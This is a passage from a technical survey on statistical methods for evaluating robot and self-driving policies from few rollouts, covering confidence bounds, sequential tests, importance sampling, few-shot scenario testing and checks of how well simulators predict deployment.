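For $n = 20$ the limit is 13.9%. With no failures, the limit is approximately $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to $-3$. An evaluator who wants to show that the failure probability is at most 1% needs 299 rollouts without a failure, and for 0.1% needs 2,995. If one rollout fails, the evaluator needs 473 rollouts instead of 299 to show the 1% limit.

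This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% error allowance covers the risk of underestimating $q$. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5% for that risk. For 20 successes in 20 trials, it reports a lower limit of 83.2% on the success rate, which means an upper limit of 16.8% on the failure rate. Either method is legitimate if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the results.

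Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, tested a controller that keeps a simulated quadcopter hovering by picking from a fixed set of feedback settings, called gains, at each decision. They compared the trained policy with two versions that sometimes pick at random and one that always does. Each of the four policies had 40 rollouts and no unsafe terminations, which the paper describes as an empirical unsafe rate of zero. The 95% upper limit on each policy's true unsafe rate is 7.2%, or about one flight in 14. Pooling all 160 rollouts gives a limit of 1.9% on the average unsafe rate of the four policies, if all the rollouts were independent.

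Tsai and colleagues base their safety claim mainly on a proof that every permitted gain keeps the quadcopter within a safe set of states. A valid proof can establish far more than 40 rollouts can. But their proof covers each gain separately, and switching between controllers that are each stable can still make the system unstable. The always-random policy switched gains an average of 987 times per ten-second rollout, so its lack of failures is the most direct evidence about switching, though the 7.2% limit applies to it too.

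### Scores between 0 and 1

Some tests give partial credit, such as 0.8 for completing four of five subtasks. For independent scores between 0 and 1 with average $\bar X$, Hoeffding's inequality gives the confidence interval

$$\bar X \pm \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error, here 0.05. For 20 rollouts the margin is 0.30, so an average score of 0.90 supports a range from 0.60 to 1. The margin depends only on $n$ and $\alpha$. As *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) explains, the formula uses the largest variance that such scores can have, 1/4, which occurs when half of them are 0 and half are 1. Scores that all lie between 0.8 and 1 vary far less, but the interval is just as wide.

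Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, construct intervals that adapt to the variance. To test whether the true mean could be $m = 0.6$, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets before each rollout that the score will exceed 0.6. After a score of $X_t$, the gambler's capital changes by a factor of

$$1 + \lambda_t (X_t - m),$$

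where $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. With $\lambda_t = 1$, a score of 0.9 multiplies the capital by 1.3 and a score of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.9.

If the true mean is 0.6, the expected factor is 1, so the game is fair and no betting strategy makes money on average. By Ville's inequality, the capital in a fair game has at most a 1/20 probability of ever reaching 20 times its starting value. The evaluator therefore rejects 0.6 at the 5% level if the gambler reaches 20 units. The evaluator repeats this calculation with the same scores for a fine grid of candidate means between 0 and 1. The candidates for which the capital has never reached 20 units form the 95% confidence interval.

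The interval is valid for any betting strategy that uses only earlier scores, but good bets make it narrower. For a test with a fixed number of rollouts, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend

$$\lambda_t = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\alpha)}{n\,\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2}},$$

where $\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2$ is an estimate of the variance from the scores so far. The gambler thus bets more when the scores vary little. A cap, typically half or three quarters of the amount that could bankrupt the gambler, prevents ruin from one bad score. Since the true mean may lie on either side of the candidate, the gambler stakes half the money on a higher mean and half on a lower one, and the evaluator rejects the candidate if either half grows to 20 units.

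For example, suppose the 20 scores alternate between 0.8 and 1.0, so their average is 0.90. With a cap of three quarters, the betting interval runs from about 0.71 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 1 for Hoeffding's. The betting interval is narrower because the scores have low variance. When Waudby-Smith and Ramdas simulated success-or-failure data with a success rate of 0.5, which gives the maximum variance, the betting method did roughly as well as the older methods.

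### Average cost and bad outcomes

An evaluator may care more about the worst rollouts than the average. Vincent and colleagues derive upper bounds for four measures of a policy's cost. They treat the simulator as a random number generator that produces one cost per rollout, so the bounds are the same for a simple cart and a hand with 20 joints. They assume that the rollouts are independent and that the simulator matches reality exactly, though they acknowledge that no simulator quite does.

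The table gives the bounds at 95% confidence. For the two tail measures it uses the worst 10% of rollouts.

| Measure | Meaning | Upper bound | Fewest rollouts for a useful bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | Share of rollouts that fail | One-sided Clopper-Pearson limit | 1 |
| Expected cost | Average over all rollouts | Observed average with extra weight on the highest possible cost | 2 |
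| Value at risk | Cost that 90% of rollouts do not exceed | One of the highest observed costs | 29 |
| Conditional value at risk | Average cost of the worst 10% of rollouts | Average of the highest observed costs with extra weight on the highest possible cost | 150 |

For failure probability, 2 failures in 20 rollouts give an upper limit of 28%.

The bound on value at risk uses the same reasoning as the zero-failure formula. If 90% of rollouts cost no more than $v$, the probability that 29 rollouts all cost less than $v$ is at most $0.9^{29}$, which is less than 5%. The evaluator can therefore use the highest of the 29 costs as an upper bound on $v$ with 95% confidence. With 100 rollouts, the evaluator can use the fifth-highest cost instead. The same method applies to the quadcopter results, where the trained policy's largest pitch angle in 40 rollouts was 0.314 radians. With 95% confidence,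 at least 92.8% of its rollouts in that simulator stay within that angle.

The bound on expected cost requires a known maximum, $J_{ub}$. Without one, a cost of a million that occurs once in 10,000 runs could dominate the average and would almost certainly not show up in a small test. Vincent and colleagues take a share $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ of the rollouts, where $\delta$ is the permitted error, and replace the cheapest costs with $J_{ub}$. If $J_{(1)} \le \dots \le J_{(n)}$ are the costs in order and $k$ is the smallest index with $k/n \ge \varepsilon$, the bound is

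$$\varepsilon J_{ub} + \Big(\frac{k}{n} - \varepsilon\Big) J_{(k)} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n} J_{(i)}.$$

With 20 rollouts and $\delta = 0.05$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.27, so the bound puts more than a quarter of the weight on the highest possible cost. The bound on conditional value at risk makes the same replacement within the worst 10%. With fewer than 150 rollouts, $\varepsilon$ exceeds 10% and this bound equals $J_{ub}$.

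Vincent and colleagues tested the four bounds on simulated walking and swimming robots with random start states. They computed each bound 1,000 times from new sets of 100 rollouts and compared it with an estimate from 10,000 rollouts. All four bounds held at least 80% of the time, the guaranteed rate in this experiment. The bounds on value at risk and failure probability were tight, while the other two were somewhat loose. If an evaluator can assume that the failure probability in deployment exceeds the simulated one by at most some amount, they can add that amount to the upper bound on failure probability.

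### Why repeats of one scenario count for less

Twenty rollouts are 20 independent pieces of evidence only if each has its own randomly drawn scenario. Suppose the success rate varies from scenario to scenario with a variance of 0.06, and results within a scenario have an average variance of 0.10. A single rollout in a fresh scenario then has a variance of 0.16, which corresponds to an overall success rate of 0.80. If the evaluator runs each of $m$ scenarios $r$ times, the variance of the average is

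$$\frac{0.06}{m} + \frac{0.10}{mr}.$$

For 20 scenarios run once each, the variance is $0.16/20 = 0.008$. For 4 scenarios run five times each, it is $0.015 + 0.005 = 0.020$, the same as for 8 independent rollouts. Even with unlimited repeats, the 4 scenarios would give a less precise estimate than 11 independent rollouts, because repeats reduce only the second term. An evaluator who enters the 20 repeated results into the Clopper-Pearson formula gets an interval that is much too narrow.

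Physical tests often repeat scenarios because setting up a new one takes time. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, tested a towel-folding robot ten times from each of five start conditions. With the variances above, those 50 trials would provide about as much evidence about start conditions in general as 11 independent trials. If the evaluator wants to know only about those five conditions, the variance between scenarios does not matter, and the variance of the average is $0.10/50 = 0.002$. The effective sample size therefore depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* applies this principle to claims about unfamiliar objects, for which the relevant number is the number of objects the robot handled, not the number of attempts.

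Rollouts in different scenarios may also be correlated. *Physical AI* mentions shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation as causes. For example, if a gripper loosens over an afternoon, all the later trials share that fault.

When an evaluator has repeated scenarios, a simple remedy is to average the repeats and treat each scenario's average as one score between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's interval and the betting interval then apply, with $n$ equal to the number of scenarios. Some repetition can still be economical if new scenarios are expensive. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per scenario is approximately

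$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of setting up a scenario}}{\text{cost of one run}} \times \frac{\text{variance within scenarios}}{\text{variance between scenarios}}}.$$

If setting up a new scenario takes five times as long as a run, the variances above give about three runs per scenario.

### Setting a pass mark

Suppose release requires a success rate of at least 0.85 in the assessment environment. If the evaluator requires 17 successes in 20 rollouts, many policies below the standard will pass by luck. A stricter pass mark reduces that risk but fails more good policies. The binomial distribution gives both probabilities, here for a policy at the 0.85 limit and one with a success rate of 0.95.

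| Rollouts | Successes required | Chance of passing at 0.85 | Chance of failing at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 40% | 8% |
| 20 | 19 | 18% | 26% |
| 20 | 20 | 4% | 64% |
| 50 | 47 | 5% | 24% |
| 100 | 92 | 3% | 6% |

The third column gives the highest chance of passing a substandard policy, because policies with success rates below 0.85 pass less often. With 20 rollouts, this chance stays below 5% only if a policy must succeed in every rollout to pass, and nearly two thirds of policies with a success rate of 0.95 would then fail. Keeping both errors reasonably small requires about 100 rollouts.

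The evaluator can also base the pass mark on a confidence limit, passing a policy only if the upper limit on its failure probability is below the permitted value. Vincent and colleagues prove that this rule passes a substandard policy with a probability no greater than the limit's error rate. They tested it on a simulated four-legged robot whose body had to stay within a certain height range. With ten rollouts, a required success rate of 0.7 and an error rate of 20%, the rule requires at least nine successes. A policy with a true success rate of 0.7 passes 15% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.9 passes 74% of the time. For 20 sets of control actions, the observed pass rates closely matched the theory.

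The evaluator has to set the pass mark before the test. An evaluator who tests many policies and keeps the one with the best score also has to correct for that selection.

### Stopping a test early

Stopping as soon as the results look convincing, or adding rollouts when they don't, makes a policy more likely to pass by luck. Suppose an evaluator passes a policy if its first 20 rollouts all succeed, and otherwise runs 30 more and passes it if at least 47 of the 50 succeed. Each rule on its own would pass a policy with a success rate of 0.85 less than 5% of the time. Together they pass it 7.2% of the time, because each extra look at the data gives it another chance to pass.

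Snyder and colleagues demonstrated the problem when comparing two policies. They simulated pairs of equally good policies and applied Barnard's test, a standard test for a fixed sample size, after every trial. This produced false positives more than the permitted 5% of the time.

A sequential test sets its thresholds so that the total probability of error stays below the limit however often the evaluator checks the results. Abraham Wald's classic version, from the 1940s, multiplies together the ratios of each result's probability under two hypotheses. If the evaluator compares success rates of 0.95 and 0.85, each success multiplies the running total by $0.95/0.85 = 1.12$ and each failure multiplies it by $0.05/0.15 = 1/3$. The policy passes when the total reaches 20 and fails when it drops to 1/20. By Ville's inequality, each of the two errors then has a probability of at most 5%. A policy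 passes after 27 straight successes, and each failure adds about ten to the number of successes it needs. It fails if its first three rollouts are failures. On average, policies with either of these success rates need about half as many rollouts as the fixed test of 100 rollouts.

Wald's test requires two specific success rates. An evaluator can choose these when testing one policy against a pass mark, but doesn't know either policy's rate when comparing two. Snyder and colleagues developed STEP for such comparisons. The evaluator sets the permitted error and the maximum number of trials. A program then calculates, for every possible pair of success counts after each trial, whether to stop. It divides the permitted error equally among the trials, so with a limit of 5% and a maximum of 500 trials, each trial adds 0.01 percentage points to the error allowed so far.

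In the towel-folding test, the two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of their 50 trials. STEP would have found the difference after 19 to 23 trials per policy, depending on the maximum number of trials allowed. For two policies that put a carrot on a plate 68% and 76% of the time, it reached no decision after 100 trials each, which does not show that the policies are equally good. Snyder and colleagues calculate that, if those were the true rates, the maximum would have to be raised to 500 trials for a reliable decision. *Physical AI* estimates that a fixed test needs about 356 trials per policy to distinguish success rates of 0.6 and 0.7 with 80% probability.

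Partial credit can reduce the number of trials needed to compare two policies. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, adapt the betting approach by multiplying the capital by $1 + \xi(r_1 - r_0)$ after each pair of trials, where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the two policies' scores and $\xi$ is the bet. They applied their method, N-SCORE, to existing results from 500 trials across five physical tasks. It would have needed 286 trials, compared with 376 for STEP, which uses only success or failure. A test based on Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's original method would have needed 260. However, the partial-credit tests compare average scores, and a policy that completes more subtasks on average may still finish the whole task less often. The scores also gave every subtask equal weight.

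An evaluator who stops early also needs a different interval for the final report. The Clopper-Pearson interval assumes a fixed number of rollouts, so it is not valid if the results determined when the test ended. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value. The betting method produces one automatically, because Ville's inequality applies to the gambler's capital at every point in the game.

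The order of the scenarios matters more in a sequential test than in a fixed one. If the tester runs all the easy scenarios first, the policy may pass before it reaches a hard one, so the tester should draw the scenarios in random order.

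## Choosing scenarios when failures are rare

If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, twenty rollouts in randomly drawn scenarios will contain no failures 99.8% of the time, giving an estimated failure rate of zero. In the other 0.2% of tests, a single failure gives an estimate of 5%, which is 500 times too high. An evaluator can learn more from the same number of rollouts by choosing scenarios in which the policy is likely to fail, but then has to account for how often those scenarios occur in deployment.

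### How many miles random testing would take

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, traffic accidents in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. By the zero-failure formula, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

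That assumes a perfect record. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about $(1.96/0.20)^2 = 96$ deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence of safety, at least for deaths and injuries.

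*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts the figure of 8.8 billion miles but questions the assumption of a 100-car fleet. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. This is a fair objection to the 400-year figure, but it doesn't help an evaluator who needs the answer before release. Putting that many cars on the road would amount to a release, and the developer would update the software many times in 14 years, so the early miles would count for less.

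### Importance sampling

Most of those miles would be uneventful. *Importance sampling* draws dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in deployment and gives their results less weight. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in deployment and $q(x)$ its probability in the test. If $C_i$ is 1 when rollout $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, C_i .$$

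A scenario that is ten times as common in the test as in deployment counts for a tenth as much. If $f(x)$ is the probability of failure in scenario $x$, the expected value of each term is $\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x) f(x)$, which is the failure rate under the deployment mix. This requires $q(x)$ to be above zero wherever the policy can fail. If the rollouts run in a simulator, any error in its physics still affects the result.

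For example, suppose that on one trip in 1,000 another car cuts in at close range. The policy crashes on 10% of these trips and on no others, so its crash rate is $0.001 \times 0.10 = 0.0001$. The evaluator runs 200 rollouts and gives each an even chance of containing a close cut-in. A cut-in then has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$, and an ordinary trip has a weight of $0.999/0.5 = 1.998$. About 100 rollouts contain a cut-in and about 10 of them end in a crash, which gives an estimate of

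$$\frac{10 \times 0.002}{200} = 0.0001 .$$

The standard error is 0.000031, and random testing would need about 105,000 rollouts to match it. Twenty rollouts of the chosen scenarios would still be too few, because the standard error would be about as large as the crash rate and 36% of 20-rollout tests would contain no crash.

The estimate becomes less reliable if the evaluator overlooks some of the scenarios in which the policy crashes. Suppose the policy also crashes on one ordinary trip in 100,000, perhaps when low sun blinds its camera. The true rate is now 0.00011. In 99.9% of tests, none of the 100 or so ordinary rollouts ends in a crash, so the evaluator still gets an estimate near 0.0001 and a small standard error. In the other 0.1%, a single crash with a weight of 1.998 adds 0.01 to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. The estimate is still correct on average, but its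 variance is about 100 times larger than before, and in most tests the evaluator sees no sign of this.

An estimate that depends mainly on one heavily weighted failure is therefore unreliable, but seeing no such failure isn't reassuring either. A hundred ordinary rollouts without a crash show only that the crash rate on ordinary trips is below 3%. The estimate of one in 10,000 relies on other evidence that ordinary trips are almost always safe. It also relies on $p(x)$ being accurate. If close cut-ins really occur on two trips in 1,000, their contribution to the estimate is half what it should be.

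An evaluator can limit the weights by drawing a share $\varepsilon$ of the scenarios from the deployment mix, since no weight can then exceed $1/\varepsilon$. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) also uses a mixture, which ensures that every scenario can occur in the test. The walking robot Go2, one of the systems it evaluates, fails 3.6 times in 10,000 rollouts, so a random test needs about 2,800 rollouts per expected failure.

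The most efficient sampling distribution is the one that minimises $\sum_x p(x)^2 f(x)/q(x)$, the mean square of the weighted results. The solution is

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)},$$

as Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) show in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. If each scenario always leads to the same outcome, this rule samples only the failures, and the estimate has no variance at all. In the example with low sun, it would give close cut-ins 9% of the rollouts instead of 50%, because ordinary trips are so common that their few crashes matter. To apply the rule exactly, however, the evaluator would need to know the failure probabilities that the test is supposed to measure.

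The weights become harder to control if the evaluator also changes what happens during a rollout, because a rollout's weight is then the product of the weights of its steps. If each step has a weight of 0.9 or 1.1 with equal probability, the mean square of the product is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 21,000 after 1,000, by which point a few rollouts dominate the average.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often failures occur

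Engineers test a policy to find failures they can fix and to estimate how often it fails before deciding whether to release it. Uesato and colleagues measured how much a trained predictor of the policy's failure probability in a given scenario helps with each task. The predictor can't learn this probability from a policy that almost never fails, so they trained it on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the policy. Those failures had already occurred during training, so no extra data collection was needed.

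They tested two kinds of policy in simulation. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a humanoid figure standing and failed if the figure fell. To find a failure, the program drew many random scenarios, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the policy failed. To estimate the failure rate, it used importance sampling with the predictor in place of $f$. The table shows how many rollouts were needed.

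| Task | Driving, random | Driving, guided | Humanoid, random | Humanoid, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median of five policies) | 1,000 | 5 | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3, with 95% reliability | 11,000 | 750 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the number of rollouts needed to find a failure by a factor of 198 in the driving task and 3,100 in the humanoid task. It reduced the number needed to estimate the failure rate by factors of only 14 and 34, because an estimate has to include every common kind of failure in the right proportion, while a search can stop at the first failure. The humanoid search was also only 61 times faster in total time, which includes the 70 minutes needed to train the predictor.

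Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. Importance sampling picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing chose.

The method assumes that the weaker versions fail in similar ways to the final one. They can fail far more often, because multiplying every predicted risk by the same number leaves the sampling distribution unchanged. But if the final policy has a new weakness, the predictor will rate the scenarios that expose it as safe, and the test will rarely include them. The paper suggests also running a random test and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

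*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to events during a rollout. Its method, *accelerated policy evaluation*, treats randomness in the environment as an adversary that makes the policy more likely to fail. At a simulated intersection, for instance, the adversary controls the other car. After every step, the program updates its estimate of the probability of a crash from the current state and makes the other car more likely to take actions that raise this probability. It also weights each step by the ratio of the action's true probability to its altered probability. The evaluator therefore needs a simulator in which the probabilities of random events are known and can be changed.

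In a small grid world with a failure rate of about 0.4%, the method reached a stable and accurate estimate after 552 episodes on average, compared with 19,306 for random testing. In the hardest driving test, where a car turning left across traffic crashed 1.70 times per million episodes, the estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes. Xu and colleagues compare this with 1,762,193 random episodes, but that many would give only a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

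Over five runs, the estimates were too high by an average of 1.08 crashes per million, and their standard deviation of 2.88 per million was larger than the true rate. About 180,000 random episodes would give the same typical error, so the saving in this test was closer to 180-fold than 1,700-fold.

An older method in the same study, the cross-entropy method, found many crashes but estimated the crash rate badly. In an easier version of the intersection, where the true rate was 6.3%, or about one turn in 16, it produced crashes more often than accelerated policy evaluation did, yet its estimate was close to zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it focused on a few kinds of crash and missed the rest.

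### Recent work on search and estimation

Some of the newest methods only look for failures. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) trains a network to predict which obstacle courses will cause trouble for a drone. The method ranked first against the 2024 and 2025 entries in an annual drone-testing competition and second against the 2026 entries. The network's predictions transferred poorly between missions with different flight paths, which suggests that an evaluator would have to retrain or extend it for new kinds of mission. The competition rank also does not measure how often the drone would crash in ordinary use.

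*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) similarly criticizes search methods for usually covering only a limited part of the failures. It proposes an importance-sampling estimator with an error guarantee that holds for a finite number of samples. Many older guarantees hold only as the number of samples grows without limit, so they are of little use to an evaluator who can run only a few rollouts.

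*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), from a different field, studies the rarest events so far. It estimates how often an agent's own random choices lead to a harmful sequence of outputs. The method alters the weights of the agent's network to make the event more common, then corrects for the change. The paper tests it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion and checks the results against independent estimates. These events occur in the network's outputs, so the results don't show whether the method would work for a robot or a car, where chance in the environment also matters.

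### Few-shot testing with a fixed set of scenarios

Even the guided methods need hundreds or thousands of rollouts, but a government agency testing cars on a track may have time for ten. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes *few-shot testing* for such cases. This method uses a fixed set of scenarios instead of random draws. A computer chooses the set in advance by trying it on *surrogate models*, simple simulated drivers that stand in for the cars the agency may later test.

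The example scenario is a cut-in, in which another car moves into the lane ahead. Two numbers describe it: the distance between the cars, up to 90 metres, and how fast that distance is changing. The probability $p(x)$ of each combination comes from records of real driving. The four surrogates use the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers follow the car ahead, with settings that range from cautious to aggressive.

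Each scenario in the set represents the cut-ins most similar to it. If $P(x)$ is the probability that the tested car crashes in scenario $x$, its true crash rate is $\mu = \sum_x p(x)P(x)$, and the estimate from $n$ scenarios is

$$\tilde\mu = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, P(x_i), \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1 .$$

In the first paper, the weight $w_i$ is the total probability of all cut-ins that are closer to $x_i$ than to any other scenario in the set. For example, if these make up 0.2% of all cut-ins and the car crashes in $x_i$, the estimate rises by 0.002.

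*Few-Shot Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Scenario Similarity Learning* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) replaces distance with a similarity measure that a network learns from the surrogates. This helps because two cut-ins that differ by half a metre may have different outcomes, while two very different ones may both be harmless. The method can also divide each possible cut-in among several test scenarios, for instance 70% to one and 30% to another.

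The program knows the true crash rate $\mu_j$ of each surrogate $j$ and can calculate the estimate $\tilde\mu_j$ that a given set of scenarios would produce. It adjusts the scenarios step by step to reduce the largest error,

$$E_{\max} = \max_j |\tilde\mu_j - \mu_j| .$$

The resulting sets contain only a few of the common, harmless cut-ins, and these have large weights. Most of the scenarios lie near the boundary between crashing and not crashing, where the surrogates behave differently.

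### The error bound and its condition

The largest error among the surrogates is also a bound for some other cars. Suppose the tested car's crash probabilities are a weighted average of the surrogates', so that $P(x) = \sum_j c_j P_j(x)$ in every scenario, where the $c_j$ are not negative and add up to 1. The estimate and the true rate then average in the same way, and so does the error:

$$|\tilde\mu - \mu| = \Big|\sum_j c_j(\tilde\mu_j - \mu_j)\Big| \le E_{\max} .$$

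The evaluator doesn't need to know the $c_j$. For a set of ten scenarios, Li, He and colleagues obtained a bound of 0.000149. They checked it on 1,000 artificial cars, made by averaging the surrogates, with crash rates from 0.00046 to 0.0049. Every error was within the bound. For the safest of these cars, the largest error was 32% of the crash rate.

This condition is strict because, in the simulation, a given car either always crashes in a given cut-in or never does, so $P(x)$ is 0 or 1. When some surrogates crash in a cut-in and others don't, their average is a fraction. Such a car can therefore meet the condition only if it crashes in exactly the same cut-ins as one of the four surrogates. A car that is slightly more cautious than one surrogate and slightly less cautious than the next does not meet it.

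For any other car, let $\Delta(x)$ be the difference between its crash probability and that of some average of the surrogates. The bound then becomes

$$|\tilde\mu - \mu| \le E_{\max} + \Big|\sum_{i} w_i \Delta(x_i)\Big| + \Big|\sum_x p(x)\Delta(x)\Big| .$$

The first added term depends on how much the car differs from the surrogates in the tested scenarios. The second is the effect of the difference on the true crash rate, and no choice of scenarios can reduce it. Neither is known before the test. If a car crashes in a type of cut-in that all the surrogates handle safely, and the set contains no scenario of that type, the estimate leaves out those crashes. A car that passes every scenario in the set gets an estimated crash rate of zero, whatever the weights are.

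To reduce the first added term, both papers penalise scenarios in which the surrogates' outcomes differ from those of the cut-ins they represent. The penalty is a rule of thumb and does not restore the guarantee. In tests with ten scenarios, it barely changed the average error but reduced the worst errors by 3% to 24%.

### Results with 5, 10 and 20 scenarios

Li, He and colleagues tested three simulated cars that do not meet the condition. The cars crash in about one in 340, one in 700 and one in 1,500 cut-ins. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true crash rate. The "distance" row uses the first paper's method.

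| Method | Scenarios | 1 in 340 | 1 in 700 | 1 in 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, as in traffic | 10 | 194% | 197% | 199% |
| Uniform over all cut-ins | 10 | 97% | 100% | 116% |
| Fixed set, distance | 10 | 36% | 40% | 75% |
| Fixed set, learned similarity | 5 | 24% | 42% | 35% |
| Fixed set, learned similarity | 10 | 20% | 27% | 31% |
| Fixed set, learned similarity | 20 | 13% | 14% | 23% |

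Always estimating zero would give an error of 100%. Random testing does worse on average because its estimate is usually zero and occasionally very high. For the first car, random testing would need about 5,000 rollouts to match the average error of the ten fixed scenarios. Li, Yang and colleagues had earlier reported similar results for the distance method on another car. They print that car's crash rate as 0.0003, but their figures for random testing fit only a rate of 0.003.

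The estimate's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of scenarios. When Li, He and colleagues used the learned weights with ten unoptimised scenarios, the average errors for the three cars were 50%, 55% and 66%. The optimised set also depends on where the optimisation starts, so they ran it 1,000 times. With ten scenarios, the worst 1% of sets for each car had errors above 36%, 59% and 60%, respectively. An agency would use only one such set, and repeating the test with it would not reveal the error.

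Some of the accuracy comes from the surrogates rather than the test. An evaluator who ran no test and guessed 0.0015, the geometric mean of the lowest and highest surrogate crash rates, would be off by 49%, 6% and 127% for the three cars. Testing on the ten scenarios gives clearly smaller errors for the first and third cars but a larger error for the second, whose crash rate happens to be near the middle of the surrogates' range.

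The three cars are also easy cases because they use the same driving formula as the surrogates, with different settings. A real self-driving car may make mistakes that no version of the formula makes. Without the penalty, the average errors with ten scenarios were still between 1.4 and 3.8 times the bound of 0.000149. Both studies took place entirely in simulation and described each scenario with only two numbers, and the second paper identifies the resources needed for larger scenario spaces as a problem for future work. Neither study compares few-shot testing with importance sampling guided by the same surrogates, which would be the most informative comparison.

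### Random, stratified, fixed and adaptive tests

A simpler alternative is *stratified* testing. The evaluator fixes the number of rollouts for each group of scenarios and then reweights the results, as with the day and night trips earlier. In the cut-in example, exactly 100 rollouts with a cut-in and 100 without would give a standard error of 0.000030, compared with 0.000031 for importance sampling. Almost all the benefit comes from giving the rare group extra rollouts. If the evaluator allocated the 200 rollouts in proportion to deployment, none would include a cut-in.

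*Adaptive* tests choose each new scenario based on the results so far. Their estimates can remain unbiased if the evaluator weights each result using the probabilities that applied when its scenario was drawn. Li, He and colleagues argue that adapting helps little in very small tests, because five or ten results contain too little information to guide the next choice.

In larger tests, many adaptive methods use the results to train a model of the tested car, then use that model to predict results for the scenarios that the test skipped. The estimate then includes the model's errors. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) addresses this by holding back some of the results, spread evenly over at least 80% of the scenario space, and training a second model on the remaining results. The test stops when the second model predicts the held-back results well enough. This is a sensible check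 for common outcomes, but a rare failure could lie in the part of the space that the held-back results don't cover, or between the held-back points.

*SimFusion* (2026), which studies driving tests that use fast and slow simulators, includes a baseline search method with a similar weakness. The method skips the slow simulator if a model's prediction, plus or minus its average error, is entirely on the passing or failing side. Errors larger than the average are common, so the method can skip a scenario in which the car would have failed.

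| Choice of scenarios | Bias | Variance | What the evaluator must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None if the scenarios follow the deployment mix | Very high for rare failures | How to draw from the deployment mix |
| Stratified | None if the shares are correct and every group gets rollouts | Low if the dangerous groups get extra rollouts | Each group's share of deployment |
| Importance sampling | None on average, but most small tests are too low if they miss a kind of failure | Low if the guess about danger is good, very high if it is poor | Scenario probabilities and roughly where the policy fails |
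| Fixed, optimised set | Unknown, with a bound only if the policy resembles the surrogates | None if the outcomes are deterministic | Scenario probabilities and good surrogates |
| Adaptive | None with correct weights; otherwise includes the model's errors | Falls as the test locates the failures, with little gain in the first few rollouts | Scenario probabilities and a reasonable starting point |

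## Checking whether assessment results predict deployment results

To find out how well a simulator or other proxy predicts deployment, an evaluator can run several policies in both settings and compare the results. This validation can take hundreds of deployment trials, so it is worthwhile mainly if the evaluator can then trust the proxy for policies that nobody has tried in deployment. Researchers usually report the average difference in score, the correlation of the scores or ranks, or the size of the ranking mistakes, though a proxy can be perfect on one of these measures and poor on another.

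### What each measure misses

Suppose there are $N$ policies, and policy $i$ has a success rate of $S_i$ in the assessment and $R_i$ in deployment. The *mean difference* is the average of $S_i - R_i$, which estimates the average representativeness gap. It can be zero even if the proxy is far off for every policy, because overestimates and underestimates cancel.

The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

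$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(R_i - \bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2 \, \sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}} .$$

The Pearson correlation between simulated and deployment scores runs from −1 to 1, and adding the same amount to every simulated score doesn't change it. The *Spearman correlation*, $\rho$, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever both sets of scores rank the policies in the same order.

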